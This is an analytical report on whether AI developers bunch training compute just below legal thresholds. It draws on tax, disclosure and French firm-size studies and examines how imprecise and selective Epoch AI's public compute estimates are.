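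Saez studied the income tax kink using married couples' tax returns from the 1960s. Blomquist and colleagues reanalysed almost the same data, and their files held about 86,000 to 100,000 returns per year. The tax rate rose from zero to an average of 16% at the kink. Saez's preferred elasticity was 0.17, which means that reported income would rise by about 1.7% if the share of each extra dollar that people kept rose by 10%.

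Chetty and colleagues used Danish tax records to study why people respond so little to many kinks. They attribute the weak response to the difficulty of changing jobs and employers' limits on working hours. Estimated elasticities were larger at larger kinks, as expected if people adjust only when they have enough to gain. A developer may similarly ignore a small saving if changing a training run means replanning its cluster and data. There would then be less bunching than the simple model predicts.

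Notches give stronger incentives. Kleven and Waseem's published paper on Pakistan, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, found large, sharp bunching below the tax notches. Yet most taxpayers in the income ranges just above the notches stayed there, even though earning less would have left them with more money.

Kleven and Waseem corrected their estimates using the people who stayed just above a tax notch, where earning less would have increased their take-home pay. If 60% of the people who should have left that range are still there, the observed bunch comes from the other 40%, and dividing it by 0.4 gives the number who would have moved if everyone could adjust. The corrected response is extremely large, but the elasticity behind it is still modest because notches penalise small increases in income so heavily. This correction can't be used for training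 runs, because a developer slightly above a compute threshold may want the extra compute.

Pakistan's notches are at round incomes, which people tend to report anyway. Kleven and Waseem therefore added terms for round numbers to their fitted curve, so that it spikes at round incomes even where the tax does not change. They count only the bunching beyond this spike as a response to the notch.

Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019) also found considerable bunching at round numbers in administrative wage data, where rounding by survey respondents cannot explain it. The missing mass was symmetrical, with fewer wages than expected both just above and just below the round numbers. A legal threshold should draw observations only from above. So if training runs pile up at 10^25 FLOP with gaps on both sides, a preference for round numbers is a better explanation than the law.

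### Public companies

The study closest to the AI case concerns American disclosure rules. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, examined three thresholds based on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. They collected the float of listed American companies from annual reports for 1994 to 2018.

Companies above each threshold had to comply with extra disclosure or governance rules. The most expensive of these rules was probably Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires a company to report on its internal financial controls and hire an outside auditor to check them.

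| Threshold | Years studied | Benefit of staying below | Largest float that a company would shrink to the threshold | Estimated net cost of crossing, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Simpler disclosures | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | Exemption from Section 404 and later filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | 2012–2018 | Several exemptions for newly listed companies | $838 million | $710,000 |

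Share prices fluctuate, so companies cannot hit an exact float, and many stop well below the threshold to be safe. This spreads out the bunch. Ewens and colleagues therefore used a "fuzzy" estimator that works with cumulative distributions. Bunching increases the number of companies at or below each float near the threshold, which makes the actual cumulative curve bulge above the counterfactual one. The area of the bulge, A, is roughly that of a triangle. Its base is Δe, the furthest distance that any company moves, and its height is f₀ × Δe, where f₀ is the counterfactual density. It follows that

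Δe = √(2A / f₀)

The estimator would also suit developers, which have their own reasons to leave a margin.

For the counterfactual, the study used years when each threshold did not apply. Companies did not bunch at the three values in those years, or at three placebo thresholds with no legal meaning. Between 2007 and 2012, companies below the $700 million threshold got 15 extra days to file their reports but none of the later exemptions, and they did not bunch there until the exemptions increased the benefit of staying below it. By the same reasoning, the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the 2023 executive order may have imposed too small a burden to cause any bunching, since it mostly required companies to share information.

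Companies reduced their float mainly by paying more to shareholders and borrowing to replace the money. Those just below a threshold were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter, when float is measured under the rules, but not in the third. The companies' float really did shrink, so this was more than misreporting, but Ewens and colleagues found no significant change in investment or other operations. Developers could respond in a similar way by moving work from training to some activity that the rules don't count.

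Most companies stayed below a threshold for only a few years before growing past it. The cuts they made to avoid crossing were also fairly small. Without the rules, a company at the $25 million threshold would have had a float at most 8% higher, and one at the $75 million threshold at most 27% higher. For comparison, the model of training runs predicts that developers would trim runs planned at up to 48% above 10^25 FLOP.

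The estimates are a useful check on the costs companies report. In surveys, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 a year for complying with Section 404. The bunching estimate at $75 million is $122,000, even though it includes the cost of meeting earlier filing deadlines. Companies may exaggerate in surveys because they hope for lighter rules. The bunching estimate is also net of any benefits of compliance, such as cheaper borrowing.

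According to Columbia Business School's summary of the study, the costs are 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. This agrees with the annual costs in the table if a company pays them forever and discounts future payments at 7%. The figure is 4.3% for the median listed company, which must comply with several sets of rules.

### French firms that declare 49 employees

France has rules like those in the invented example, and many firms there declare 49 employees on their tax returns, while far fewer declare 50. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used data on all firms from 2002 to 2007 to estimate what these rules cost the economy. Their working paper put the loss below 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely and above 5% if wages could not fall. According to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent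 Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), the version published in 2016 put the loss at 3.4% of GDP, or €92 billion at 2019 values.

Askenazy and colleagues doubted that firms were really stopping at 49. Most research on the threshold had relied on the number of employees each firm reported on its tax return. French employers must also send the social security authorities a record of every employee's pay and dates of employment. Askenazy and colleagues used these records to recount each firm's workforce using the tax form's definition. There is a large spike at 48 and 49 employees in the tax returns but none in the recalculated figures.

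They then compared the two figures for each firm, using data from 2002 to 2015. The figures often differ slightly for innocent reasons, and about half of firms well below the threshold declared fewer employees than the social security records show. Near 50 employees, about 70% did. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, so that both declared 49. The pattern was weaker but still present among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

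Askenazy and colleagues tested whether firms really had 49 employees and errors in the recalculated figures were hiding the spike. Such errors should go in both directions, making some firms with 49 employees appear to have 50 and others 48. There should then be a spike at 48 among firms that seem to declare one employee too many, but the researchers found none.

Firms could misreport their employee count because nobody checked it. The tax authorities generally did not use the count to calculate tax, so a false one carried no fine. The law based the main duties on a different measure, the number of full-time equivalent workers, but unions and employees could see only the declared count, not the records needed to calculate full-time equivalents. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce reached 50, but it did not jump when the number of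 full-time equivalent workers reached 50.

Even auditors with full access to the records could disagree. In one case that reached France's highest civil court, the works council's auditor calculated that a firm had 50.31 workers in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. The court accepted the works council's figure in 2017. The two figures differed by less than 1% but fell on opposite sides of the 50-worker threshold. Two reasonable ways of counting training compute could easily differ by more than that.

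Askenazy and colleagues found little sign that the threshold held firms back. Firms that declared 49 employees grew about as much as those that declared 50 or more, and were no less productive. The rules may still have had some real effect, since the recalculated workforce changed slightly less from year to year in firms just below the threshold. Garicano and colleagues also checked their results against an official measure based on social security records, so they did not depend entirely on declared figures. Still, researchers using only the tax returns would have mistaken many firms that misreported their workforce for firms that had stopped growing.

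Bunching in the compute figures that developers report would raise the same doubt. The obvious check is to compare those figures with independent estimates based on other information, such as the number of chips and the length of the run. If only the reported figures bunch, the likely explanation is the way developers count. But the independent estimates would have to be accurate enough to show bunching, and the public information on training runs is far less accurate than the French social security records were.

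### What a single distribution can show

Estimates of the elasticity depend on an assumption that researchers cannot test with the data. In the equation B ≈ h × Δz, they observe B but need to know both h and Δz. They can't observe h, the density of people who would have been just above the threshold, because those people are now at the threshold.

The same observed distribution is consistent with different elasticities, depending on the true density just above $50,000. In the earlier example, 200 extra taxpayers and a density of 20 per $100 gave an elasticity of 0.07. If the true density was 40 per $100, the same 200 people came from a range only $500 wide, and the elasticity is 0.035. If it was 10 per $100, the elasticity is 0.14.

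Blomquist and colleagues proved more generally that, at a kink, any elasticity above zero can produce the observed distribution exactly if people's preferences are distributed in the right way. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) make the same criticism in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, describing the problem as one equation with two unknowns.

Saez and Kleven argued that this matters little when a kink is small, because any smooth distribution is nearly straight over a short enough range. Blomquist and colleagues reply that the argument is circular. The width of the range depends on the elasticity, so a researcher who doesn't know the elasticity can't tell whether the range is short. Fitting a polynomial doesn't solve the problem, because it just assumes that the curve continues in the same way across the unobserved part.

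They used the 1960s tax returns to show how much this matters in practice. The bounds in the last column require only the weaker assumption that the hidden density lies between its values at the two edges of the window.

| Income left out on each side of the kink | Elasticity by Saez's method | Elasticity by Chetty and colleagues' method | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
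| $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

Widening the window from $1,000 to $4,000 more than quadruples the estimate from Saez's method. With the widest window, the bounds range from no response to a very strong one. The tax data had tens of thousands of observations a year, so small samples explain little of these differences.

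The criticism mostly concerns the size of the response. Blomquist and colleagues accept that if a positive share of people have exactly the threshold income, some of them must be responding to the tax, because a smooth distribution would put almost nobody at that exact value. Some policy questions can also be answered without estimating an elasticity. Moore, for example, shows how to use bunching directly to predict how moving a tax bracket would affect revenue.

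For AI models, however, even the existence of a response is hard to establish this way. Developers leave a margin below the threshold and outsiders work with estimates of training compute, so any bunching would appear as a broad hump, perhaps between 7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A hump can also occur there without any law, for instance if many developers have similar budgets. To judge whether the hump is excessive, researchers have to assume what shape the distribution would have without the law.

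One way economists make do with weaker assumptions is to report bounds, as in the table. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (Goff, 2022) considers which restrictions on the shape of the distribution are plausible. One such restriction is that the density falls as income rises, which is natural when a threshold is in the upper tail. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that larger training runs are rarer than smaller ones. This is reasonable for all models together, but less so for the leading developers' main models, which cluster around whatever size is typical that year.

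Another approach uses other characteristics of the people or firms, known as covariates. If researchers can use data on people far from the threshold to estimate how income depends on education and occupation, they can predict how many people should be close to it. For training runs, the covariates might be a developer's funding, its number of chips, and the size of its previous model. The prediction still depends on assumptions about what the covariates don't explain.

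The most convincing approach is to compare the data with a distribution from a time or place without the threshold, as Ewens and colleagues did. Goff notes that researchers often have access to one. They then assume that the two distributions would match if not for the threshold, rather than assume the shape of a curve. They can partly check this by comparing the distributions far from the threshold.

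Researchers can also follow the same people or firms over time. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods detected bunching too often in simulations based on household incomes, and overestimated it in data on charities. One reason is that these methods ignore how an organisation's size this year depends on its size last year. With several years of data on each organisation, researchers can test whether its growth slows as it approaches the threshold.

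### Applying the methods to training runs

The successful studies had several advantages, and training runs share only some of them.

| What helped the studies | Example | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Many observations | About 86,000 to 100,000 American tax returns a year; a few thousand listed companies | A few hundred near the thresholds at most |
| Accurate figures | Incomes on tax returns; public float in annual reports | Often only outside estimates |
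| Control over the figure | Companies could borrow to reduce their float | Yes, since developers plan compute in advance |
| A threshold that people knew about and had reason to avoid | Pakistan's tax notches | Partly, since the EU threshold was known by 2024 but fines became possible only in August 2026 |
| A period without the threshold | Years before or after each disclosure rule | Yes, but models were much smaller then |
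| Placebo thresholds | Float values with no legal meaning | Yes, but with few models near each one |
| A second, independent measure | French social security records | Estimates from chips and running time, where developers disclose them |
| Repeated observations of the same unit | Marx's charities | A few developers, each with a short series of models |

The small number of models would matter less if the other conditions were good. In the earlier example, 30 models were planned at sizes spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. About five of them would be up to 48% above the lower threshold, the range in which the model predicts that developers would trim their runs. If the distribution continues evenly below the threshold, a band of the same width there would contain another five. If the developers of all five models above the threshold trimmed their runs, all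 ten models would be below it. With no bunching, each model would be equally likely to be on either side, and the chance of all ten being below would be about 1 in 1,000.

If only two of the five developers trimmed their runs, however, the split would be seven to three. Chance alone would put seven or more of the ten models below the threshold about 17% of the time, so this split would be weak evidence of bunching. Errors in the compute estimates make bunching even harder to detect. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to be above the threshold nearly half the time.

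The usual statistics also become unreliable with so few cases. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang 2026) studies kinks where only a handful of people bunch. If a sample contains no bunchers, the standard confidence interval shrinks to a single point, implying no uncertainty. If a threshold produces two bunchers on average, about 14% of samples will contain none, so an interval that should be right 95% of the time could be right at most 86% of the time. Huang proposes an interval based on exact probabilities for small counts, which avoids this failure but can be very wide. It also assumes that bunchers are exactly at the threshold, which developers probably would not be.

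Fitting a smooth curve would also be difficult. Blomquist and colleagues used a seventh-order polynomial, which has eight coefficients, when they applied Chetty and colleagues' method to the tax returns. Sixty AI models spread over 20 bins would average three per bin, and random variation alone would commonly move each count by one or two, so a polynomial that flexible would fit the noise. A straight line or simple declining curve would be safer, but the result would then depend heavily on which one the researcher chose.

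The rapid growth of training compute limits comparisons with earlier years. If the compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, a typical leading run from two years ago used 1/25 as much compute as one today, so the old distribution is a poor guide to how many models to expect near 10^25 FLOP now. Growth also makes it harder to follow individual developers, because one that goes from 4 × 10^24 FLOP to 2 × 10^25 in a year has passed the threshold without training a model near it.

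Placebo thresholds are easier to find. None of the laws in the first section uses 10^24 FLOP, which is as round a number as 10^25. If models pile up just below 10^24 as well as 10^25, the law is probably not the reason. Checking less round values, such as 5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, could show how often a pile of the same size appears by chance.

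## How public compute estimates are made and how wrong they can be

Epoch AI's database is the largest public collection of training compute figures. It combines numbers that developers publish with estimates by Epoch AI's staff. In November 2026 it covered 3,731 models. *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, gives a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%.

The data needed for further estimates is also scarce. The database has a parameter count for 64% of models, the number of chips for 23%, the length of the training run for 15%, and the share of peak speed the chips achieved for 2%.

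### Routes to an estimate

If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure. Inflection AI, for example, reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, according to Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above the EU threshold. Even a reported figure can be too coarse for a bunching test. Anything from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, so the rounded figure doesn't show whether a model exceeded 10^25, the level above which the EU presumption applies.

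Without a reported figure for training compute, Epoch AI prefers to estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This works well when the developer discloses both numbers, but Epoch AI notes that some developers say only that they used "trillions" of data points or trained for "months".

The next option is to count chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

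Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30% to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. The chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

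ImageGPT is so far below the legal thresholds that the assumed 30% utilisation hardly matters. It would matter a great deal for a developer that disclosed using 8,000 H100s for 40 days. At peak speed those chips would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run would have used 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.37 × 10^25 at 50%. It would have crossed the EU threshold if utilisation exceeded about 37%. Chips also run faster at lower precision, so outsiders may have to guess the number format too. Epoch AI says the choice of format could change the compute estimate by a factor of four for MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report the precision.

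The two methods can agree closely. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, the chip count gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the parameters and tokens give 8.4 × 10^23, a difference of 9%. But near the 10^25 threshold, a difference of that size could put a run below the threshold by one method (9.5 × 10^24 FLOP) and above it by the other (1.03 × 10^25).

Some estimates are calculated from the cost of training. Epoch AI put Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by combining its known training cost with the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had only Anthropic's comments, which suggested a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars", and from these it inferred a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That range runs almost exactly from the European threshold to the American one.

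Estimates can also involve judgement. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2 and so probably used at least as much compute. This is sensible, but a developer with improved methods could also have produced a better model with less compute.

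### Benchmark imputation

When developers disclose almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by doing more computation when they answer.

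To check the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated them from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. It published these examples:

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Imputed FLOP | Imputed ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
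| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Imputation put two models, Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model, above the EU threshold when they were below it. Five of the seven estimates are too high. Seven is too few to establish a bias, but there is good reason to expect overestimates for newer models, because training methods improve and a later model reaches the same score with less compute than the curve implies. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

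The same bias would affect estimates for developers that avoid the threshold. If a developer cuts a planned run from 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.5 × 10^24 and makes up the lost quality with cleaner data, its model will get the test scores of the larger run. Compute imputed from those scores will tend to be near 1.3 × 10^25, so the better the developer makes up the lost quality, the harder the cut is to detect in imputed data.

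Regulators would have a similar difficulty. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That check could catch a developer that understates its compute, but it would also flag one that trained a smaller model efficiently.

### Confidence labels and missing figures

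Epoch AI gives each record a confidence label. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% intervals. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth in either direction, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. For a model recorded at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the intervals are:

| Label | Lower end | Upper end |
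|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 9.5 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

All three intervals include the EU threshold, and the Speculative one includes the American threshold as well.

Epoch AI's confidence labels are a poor guide to which figures are precise enough for a bunching test. The label "Confident" applies both to figures reported by the developer and to hardware estimates that use a guessed utilisation. It also covers parameters and dataset size, so a record can be labelled Confident without a compute figure, as Claude Fable 5's is. The database's separate field for estimation method is a better way to select data, since it distinguishes reported figures and direct calculations from imputed ones.

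The newest models usually have no compute estimate. A table that Epoch AI published in August includes 31 distinct models dated 2026, and only two have estimates: DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24. Both estimates are rated only Likely. Both models are Chinese and have downloadable parameters, so no American model from 2026 has an estimate. The table puts six models from 2025 above 10^25 FLOP, with three of those estimates rated Likely, three Speculative and none Confident.

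The 2026 gap is especially damaging at 10^26 FLOP because most of the first models released under California's law have no public compute estimate.

Epoch AI's estimates also change. In mid-2025 it imputed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, but its August 2026 table gives 3.8 × 10^26. The revised estimate is about six times higher and moved the model above the American threshold more than a year after its release. Claude Opus 4 had an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, labelled Speculative, in the earlier list and has none in the later table. A researcher who counts models near a threshold should therefore choose a version of the database in advance and check whether another version gives the same result.

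### What the errors do to a bunch

Epoch AI's check of its imputations can be used to estimate roughly how much of a bunch would remain in imputed data. Epoch AI has not published such an estimate. The one here assumes that imputation errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and centred on the true value.

A factor of 2.2 is 0.34 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the errors are normally distributed on that scale, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.34/0.8, or about 0.43.

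Suppose every developer that avoids the EU threshold trains at exactly 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 0.022 below 10^25 on the same scale. About 48% of the imputed figures for these models would then be above 10^25, and only about 9% would be between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. The result changes little if the reported 5.0 is instead the error that only one estimate in 20 exceeds. The standard deviation is then 0.36, and the share in the band rises to 11%.

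The same calculation works for other kinds of estimate:

| Kind of estimate | Standard deviation (base-10 log) | Share above 10^25 | Share between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens disclosed, typical error of 5% | 0.02 | 15% | 85% |
| Chips and time disclosed, utilisation probably 30% to 50% | 0.07 | 37% | 50% |
| Confident, errors as wide as the label allows | 0.29 | 47% | 13% |
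| Imputed from benchmarks | 0.43 | 48% | 9% |
| Likely, errors as wide as the label allows | 0.61 | 49% | 6% |
| Speculative, errors as wide as the label allows | 0.91 | 49% | 4% |

Most of the bunching below a threshold remains visible when compute estimates are based on good disclosure, and about half remains when they are based on hardware. Almost none remains with imputed figures, because the band below the threshold would contain nearly as many models even if no developer had avoided crossing it.

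In the earlier example of 30 planned models, about five developers trim their runs to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With perfect data, this would raise the number of models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 from about three to eight. With imputed data, the expected number would rise only from 2.91 to 2.93, because the errors would scatter the five models' estimates about as widely around 9.5 × 10^24 as around their original sizes.

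Counting models on each side of the threshold is only slightly better. In that example, all ten models closest to the threshold would appear below it if the data were accurate. An analyst who knew which ten models to look at but had only imputed figures would see about 5.5 of them below the threshold on average, compared with 5 if no developer had trimmed a training run. To detect that difference reliably, the analyst would need roughly 800 models planned within a factor of 1.48 of the threshold.

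Finding no bunching in imputed data is therefore almost no evidence that developers ignore the law. Apparent bunching in such data would need another explanation, because real avoidance would be very unlikely to produce it.

### Which models get into the data

Accurate estimates would still mislead if the database left out models on one side of a threshold more often than the other. Epoch AI's *Downloads* recommends a subset of "notable" models for analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results, historical significance, or a high training cost. Staff can also add models they consider equally important.

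Under the cost criterion, a model qualifies as notable if it cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. At Clark's price of $10.4 million for 10^25 FLOP, a model at the EU threshold stops qualifying on cost once the most expensive model costs more than $1.04 billion. It must then meet another criterion, and a small, cheap model from a company that does not compete at the frontier may not meet any, even though such companies have the most to gain from staying below the threshold. Epoch AI similarly warns that its forecasts of how many models will exceed a given threshold increasingly undercount as the threshold falls behind the frontier.

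Epoch AI's file of large-scale models is a better starting point for a bunching test because it includes models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, a fixed cutoff well below both legal thresholds. It is still limited to models that Epoch AI's staff find, and they can take months to add less prominent ones.

Another rule could hide bunching within a single company. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI prefers to record the one that used the most compute. A developer might train its largest model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and trim a medium-sized one from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24. The database would miss the trimmed model if it included only the largest.

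Models that nobody outside the company knows about are also missing, because Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that a model exists. If a developer trains such a model above the EU threshold, the public data look the same as if it had stopped below the threshold.

Selective disclosure could instead create the appearance of bunching where there is none. A developer with a model just below the threshold has some reason to publish its training compute, because the figure shows that the presumption does not apply. A developer with a model just above may prefer not to publish, particularly if it hopes to dispute how the Commission counts compute. If developers publish figures for all five models just below the threshold but only two of five just above, the data will show five models against two even though nobody changed a training run.

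It is hard to say whether this happens, because many developers are secretive for commercial reasons. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the least disclosed subjects. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, found no information on the training hardware for at least 40% of top models. Neither finding distinguishes models just above a threshold from those just below it.

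The two 2026 models that have estimates are both below 10^25 FLOP, which fits selective disclosure. A simpler explanation is that these models have estimates because anyone can download their parameters and count them, and are below the threshold because their developers have less compute than the leading American companies. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to check whether the same developers disclosed less when their own models crossed the threshold.

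### What the law counts

Even a perfect estimate of the compute in Epoch AI's database could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold, because the law counts different things. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how providers should calculate the EU figure. As a general rule, a provider must count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The main differences are these:

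| Activity | EU guidelines | Epoch AI's database |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Count | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before release | Count | *Records* includes fine-tuning in the total; *Estimation* assigns it to a separate field |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Separate field |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Separate field |
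| Training the models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Count | Includes pretrained base models |

The separate field for synthetic data appears in a March 2026 copy of the database on DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets.

Under the guidelines, providers may leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, then distil it into a model whose counted compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The parent's compute would count only towards the parent's classification.

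Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run, causes the most trouble for estimates near the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. Epoch AI's August 2026 table implies about 6%, since it lists 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, the model that DeepSeek built R1 on, and 3.5 × 10^24 for R1.

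If post-training takes 20% of the total, any model whose main run used more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds 10^25 under the EU rules. A calculation from parameters and training tokens would often miss the post-training and place the model between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. The developer would then appear to have stopped just short of the threshold when it had crossed it. The same mistake could occur at 10^26, since California's law also counts post-training.

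Synthetic data can add even more. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of the cost of training on it. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. Writing them takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

and the provider must count all of it, because the European Commission includes discarded samples. If the new model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens in total, the training run takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the parameters and tokens would place the model just below the threshold, while the legal total would be 1.7 × 10^25.

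Read literally, the guidelines' exemption for public data would let this developer leave out the 8 × 10^24 FLOP if the synthetic data were publicly accessible. Publishing the data could therefore bring the legal total below 10^25 without changing the model, which would be a reporting response.

Providers also have some freedom in how they measure compute. The Commission accepts estimates based on hardware or on a model's architecture, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An honest report of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable even if the true total is 1.23 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both kinds of estimate, because a large gap between them could expose a false figure. If only one is required, a provider whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold has an obvious reason to report the lower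 one.

Anyone counting models must also decide whether a modified version is a separate model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list similarly does not count variants of the same base model separately.

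This is harder to apply when developers update their models every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, and outsiders generally cannot tell which of these began with a new training run and which continued from an earlier one. If several versions share a base model, counting each version separately would count one decision about compute several times, and a single base model near a threshold could look like a small bunch.

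Researchers cannot yet convert the database's figures into the totals that legal thresholds count. They would need each model's post-training compute, and Epoch AI's database has a fine-tuning figure for only 260 of its 3,731 models.

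## What the public estimates show around 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's public estimates show no cluster of models just below either threshold. Six models are in the narrow band just above 10^25 FLOP, where avoidance should leave a gap, and only two are in the equally wide band just below it. There are hardly any models around 10^26. This is weaker evidence against avoidance than it looks, because nearly all of these models came out before the European duties applied, and several of the estimates closest to the threshold are little better than guesses.

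Nobody appears to have published a bunching study of training compute. The counts here are original, although every estimate in them is Epoch AI's.

### The data and the counting rules

The counts combine two snapshots of Epoch AI's data. The mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, 25 of them with a numerical estimate, but it excludes models below the threshold. *Compute-intensive models*, a table whose newest entries date from March 2025, includes models both above and below it.

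The database has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* dates its latest update to 24 November 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes a download updated daily, so anyone can repeat the count. A newer copy would probably add few compute estimates near the thresholds, because almost no model from 2026 had an estimate in Epoch AI's August 2026 table.

The count includes each base model once, so it excludes fine-tuned versions such as DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's variant of Llama 3.1 70B. It also excludes Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters, training tokens and chip-hours as Llama 3.1 70B. The upper end of each band is 1.26 times its lower end, so ten bands span a factor of ten.

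An estimate counts as high-confidence if Epoch AI labels it "Confident" or "High-precision" in one snapshot and doesn't give it a weaker label in the other. ByteDance's Doubao-pro doesn't qualify. Epoch AI labels its estimate "High-precision" in the mid-2025 list but "Speculative" in the table, since both the parameter count and the amount of training data are guesses.

### Models near 10^25

These are the models between 6.31 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The confidence labels come from *Compute-intensive models*, except for Pangu Ultra, which is only on the mid-2025 list.

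| Band (10^24 FLOP) | Model | Developer | Release | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.31–7.94 | TeleChat2-115B | China Telecom | September 2024 | 6.9 | Unverified |
| | PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | 7.3 | Likely |
| | GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | July 2024 | 7.4 | Speculative |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 7.8 | Confident |
| | Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 7.86 | Confident |
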